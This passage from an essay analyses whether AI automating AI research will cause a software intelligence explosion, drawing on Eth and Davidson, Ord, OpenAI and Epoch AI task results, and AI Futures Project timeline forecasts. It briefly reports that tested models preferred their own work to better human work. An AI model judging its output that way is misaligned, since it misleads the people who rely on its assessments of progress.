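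The calculation depends on training runs getting shorter without limit, which Ord considers highly unlikely. If no run can take less than a month, ten runs take nearly a year instead of seven and a half months. A lab that uses its gains to shorten runs also has less left for improving its models, so an r only slightly above 1 may not be enough for an explosion.

People might also deliberately limit the pace of progress. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which Yudkowsky's narrow-window argument treats as a coincidence. Eth and Davidson pointed out that many countries stayed close to a similar threshold for long periods during the COVID pandemic, with each patient infecting about one other person, as governments imposed restrictions when cases rose and lifted them when cases fell. The public might likewise demand barriers when AI progress seemed frightening and remove them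 when it seemed slow. In 2008, Goetz declined to assume that this kind of negative feedback would be absent. One of Eth and Davidson's proposals would formalize it by having companies promise not to let software progress exceed, for example, five times its recent pace until they had specific safeguards in place.

### What AI agents do in research now

When Eth and Davidson wrote in early 2025, AI mostly helped researchers with pieces of code. OpenAI now estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its estimate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

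EconoTimes reports the company's caution that researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and may have changed their choices between March and October. If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers who came to trust their agents more may instead have given them harder work, which would tend to lower the success rate.

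The uneven results also limit the overall gain, by Amdahl's law. If a project's hours were split equally between monitoring and serving code, and agents instantly finished the share of the work they succeed at, people would still have 48 of every 100 hours to do, so the project would go about twice as fast. Even if agents succeeded at all the monitoring work, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast, because people would still have to do three quarters of the work on serving code.

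Epoch AI tested models on a fixed set of jobs from its own office, which avoids the problem of researchers choosing what to delegate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the jobs, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judge the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 percent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

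The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher at OpenAI can delegate a well-defined three-hour job and still decide what to do with the result. Epoch AI's tasks leave more of that decision to the model. According to Hong, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious fault in a system meant to judge its own improvements.

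But a score of zero completed tasks doesn't measure how fast models are approaching the standard. Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, and two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. If one flaw is enough to fail a job, a modest further improvement may let models pass many jobs at once, so people who forecast automation from the number of jobs completed so far may be surprised by how fast it advances.

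In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

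### Why a speed-up does not show that r is above 1

All of this is evidence that AI speeds up research, but the same speed-up can come before an explosion or a fizzle.

Eth and Davidson distinguished the initial speed-up from what follows it. They estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, the supply of research labour would jump at once. They guessed that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months. This jump would happen at any value of r, because it comes from the number of new researchers, not from how fast they improve themselves.

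If the first doubling of software after the takeover lasts a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days with r at 3, or 41, 55 and 74 days with r at 0.7. Even in the slower case, a fizzle, software improves roughly 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that leading systems now improve 64-fold a year, counting better chips and bigger budgets as well as software. So a fizzle could look a lot like today's progress for a year or so, except that it would start from machines that can already do all AI research.

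While automation is incomplete, even several years of accelerating progress are ambiguous evidence about an explosion. Research goes twice as fast if agents instantly do half of the work, four times as fast if they do three quarters, and ten times as fast if they do nine tenths. Observers would see repeated accelerations, with the largest coming last. These gains end when agents do all the work, and whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r.

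A direct test would compare software progress with research effort, including the agents' work. That work is hard to measure. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. If dollar value measured effort, the agents' contribution would be doubling about every six weeks. But some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, and some of the agents' work may be of little use. OpenAI has repeated a proposal that all labs publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Figures on effort and software progress from several companies would narrow the range for r more than another survey of how productive researchers feel.

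### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, uses evidence of this kind to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. In its computer model, better AI speeds up AI research. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

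The group's dates moved a lot during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates in August were only slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that by then the model also used the companies' revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

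The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

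Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They concluded that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2 to the power 0.8. This puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By the formula for σ, if computing power stays the same and counts equally with labour, a 1.7-fold speed-up takes 2.9 times as much labour when σ is 1, and 5.7 times as much when σ is 0.5.

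They checked the date with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Does it model further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI adds to their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 | No |
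| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Only as far as the trend reflects it |
| Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Yes, and it assumes a software intelligence explosion |
| The group's own model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

Most of these methods extend a trend, so the 2027 date depends mainly on METR's estimate and on recent trends continuing for another year, and hardly at all on r. The value of r matters much more to the forecast that AI will outdo experts at nearly everything before 2028, because that forecast leaves only months between the superhuman researcher and the later milestone. Davidson's model assumes that r is above 1, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

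METR's estimate is 2, but it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration across that range, its contribution could be from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as the contribution in May in one version of their calculation, so at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution has barely changed since then. Adding that May figure to the group's model also moves the model's date later than February 2027.

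Even with Kokotajlo's settings, that model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a probability of less than 4 percent. The group keeps only the simulated futures that match the measured speed-up, so it relies on a small fraction of the output of a model that had just missed badly. The group looked for the cause of the miss and reached no firm conclusion. A surprise this large should move a forecaster towards earlier dates, but it should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Moving by a year or more on one estimate of one company is a strong reaction, although the trends that don't rely on the group's model give dates that are not much later.

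Others expect slower progress, for different reasons. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to hold research back, but still has a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. That target is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a stronger system, and the difference is more significant because a company has commercial reasons to set its targets early.

Ord gives no date, but he expects the generation time to have a minimum, which he considers more important than r and which affects what happens after the milestone. If training a successor or testing an idea always takes at least a few weeks, only a handful of rounds fit into the months that Lifland and colleagues allow between the superhuman researcher and an AI that beats every expert. Each round would then have to bring a large gain.

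Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, made a slower forecast after trying to hand his own job to AI in February. As Hong and colleagues recount, the AI failed every task, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. His forecast depends on how long AI will take to go from doing most of a job to doing all of it, and requires no assumption about r. The 17-point gain in the autumn suggests that the wait may be shorter than he thought for some of the work.
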